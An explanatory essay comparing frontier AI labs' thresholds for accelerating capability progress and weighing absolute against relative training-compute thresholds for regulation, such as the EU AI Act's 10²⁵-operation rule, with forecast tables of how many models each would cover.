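| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" | Undefined |

OpenAI's threshold looks two and a half times as high as Anthropic's, but measured in growth factors, it is more than 700 times as high. By the time progress reached OpenAI's threshold, the runaway Anthropic describes would already be under way, so the two thresholds serve different purposes. OpenAI's requirement that the pace last several months prevents a single lucky release from triggering the threshold, but it also delays the alarm when progress is fastest.

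Google DeepMind's wording can adapt to evidence that nobody foresaw, but it lets the company choose the baseline after seeing the data. When progress is accelerating, a more recent baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. If the pace of progress rises by 30% every year, each year is only 1.3 times as fast as the one before, so a company that always compares with the previous year never sees a doubling. A company that compares with the first year sees one in the fourth year, when progress is 2.2 times as fast.

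### Absolute and relative compute thresholds

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they set thresholds for model size. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is absolute, meaning it stays the same until officials change it. A relative threshold moves with the frontier and might cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far.

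*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each kind would catch.

| Threshold | Models caught | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 103 to 306 in total | By the end of 2028 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 45 to 148 in total | By the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 each year | 2025 to 2028 |

The first two rows are 90% intervals for a running total, while the last gives median forecasts for each year. Over four years, the relative threshold would cover about 60 models, so its count is closer to the others than it looks. The important difference is that the number of new models above either absolute threshold grows every year, while the number near the frontier stays about the same.

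Training compute has grown about 5x a year. The largest known run in July 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the EU threshold. After three more years at that pace, the largest run would be 6,250 times the threshold. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would stay about 17 months behind it at the same pace.

Relative thresholds suit a regulator whose limited staff can examine about 15 models a year but not 100. They also focus attention on the models most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. A fixed threshold that once covered only frontier models will eventually cover many ordinary ones, and the paperwork for those may bring little benefit.

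Absolute thresholds make more sense if the danger comes from what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been just inside the relative threshold in July 2025. A year later, with the frontier five times as large, a run using the same number of operations would fall outside it. If algorithms had meanwhile become three times as efficient, the later model would be more capable and could do more to help someone build a weapon.

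An absolute threshold is also easier to apply than a relative one. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross 10²⁵ operations, but it can't know how that model compares with a rival's secret run. Under a relative threshold, one company could release its competitors from oversight by training a model ten times as large as anyone else's.

Officials can revise an absolute threshold as evidence changes, and the EU's law gives the European Commission that power. That seems better than a threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run, provided officials make the revisions. Neither kind of threshold covers the danger that Anthropic's rule addresses, since a company could double its pace of progress through better algorithms without training a larger model.
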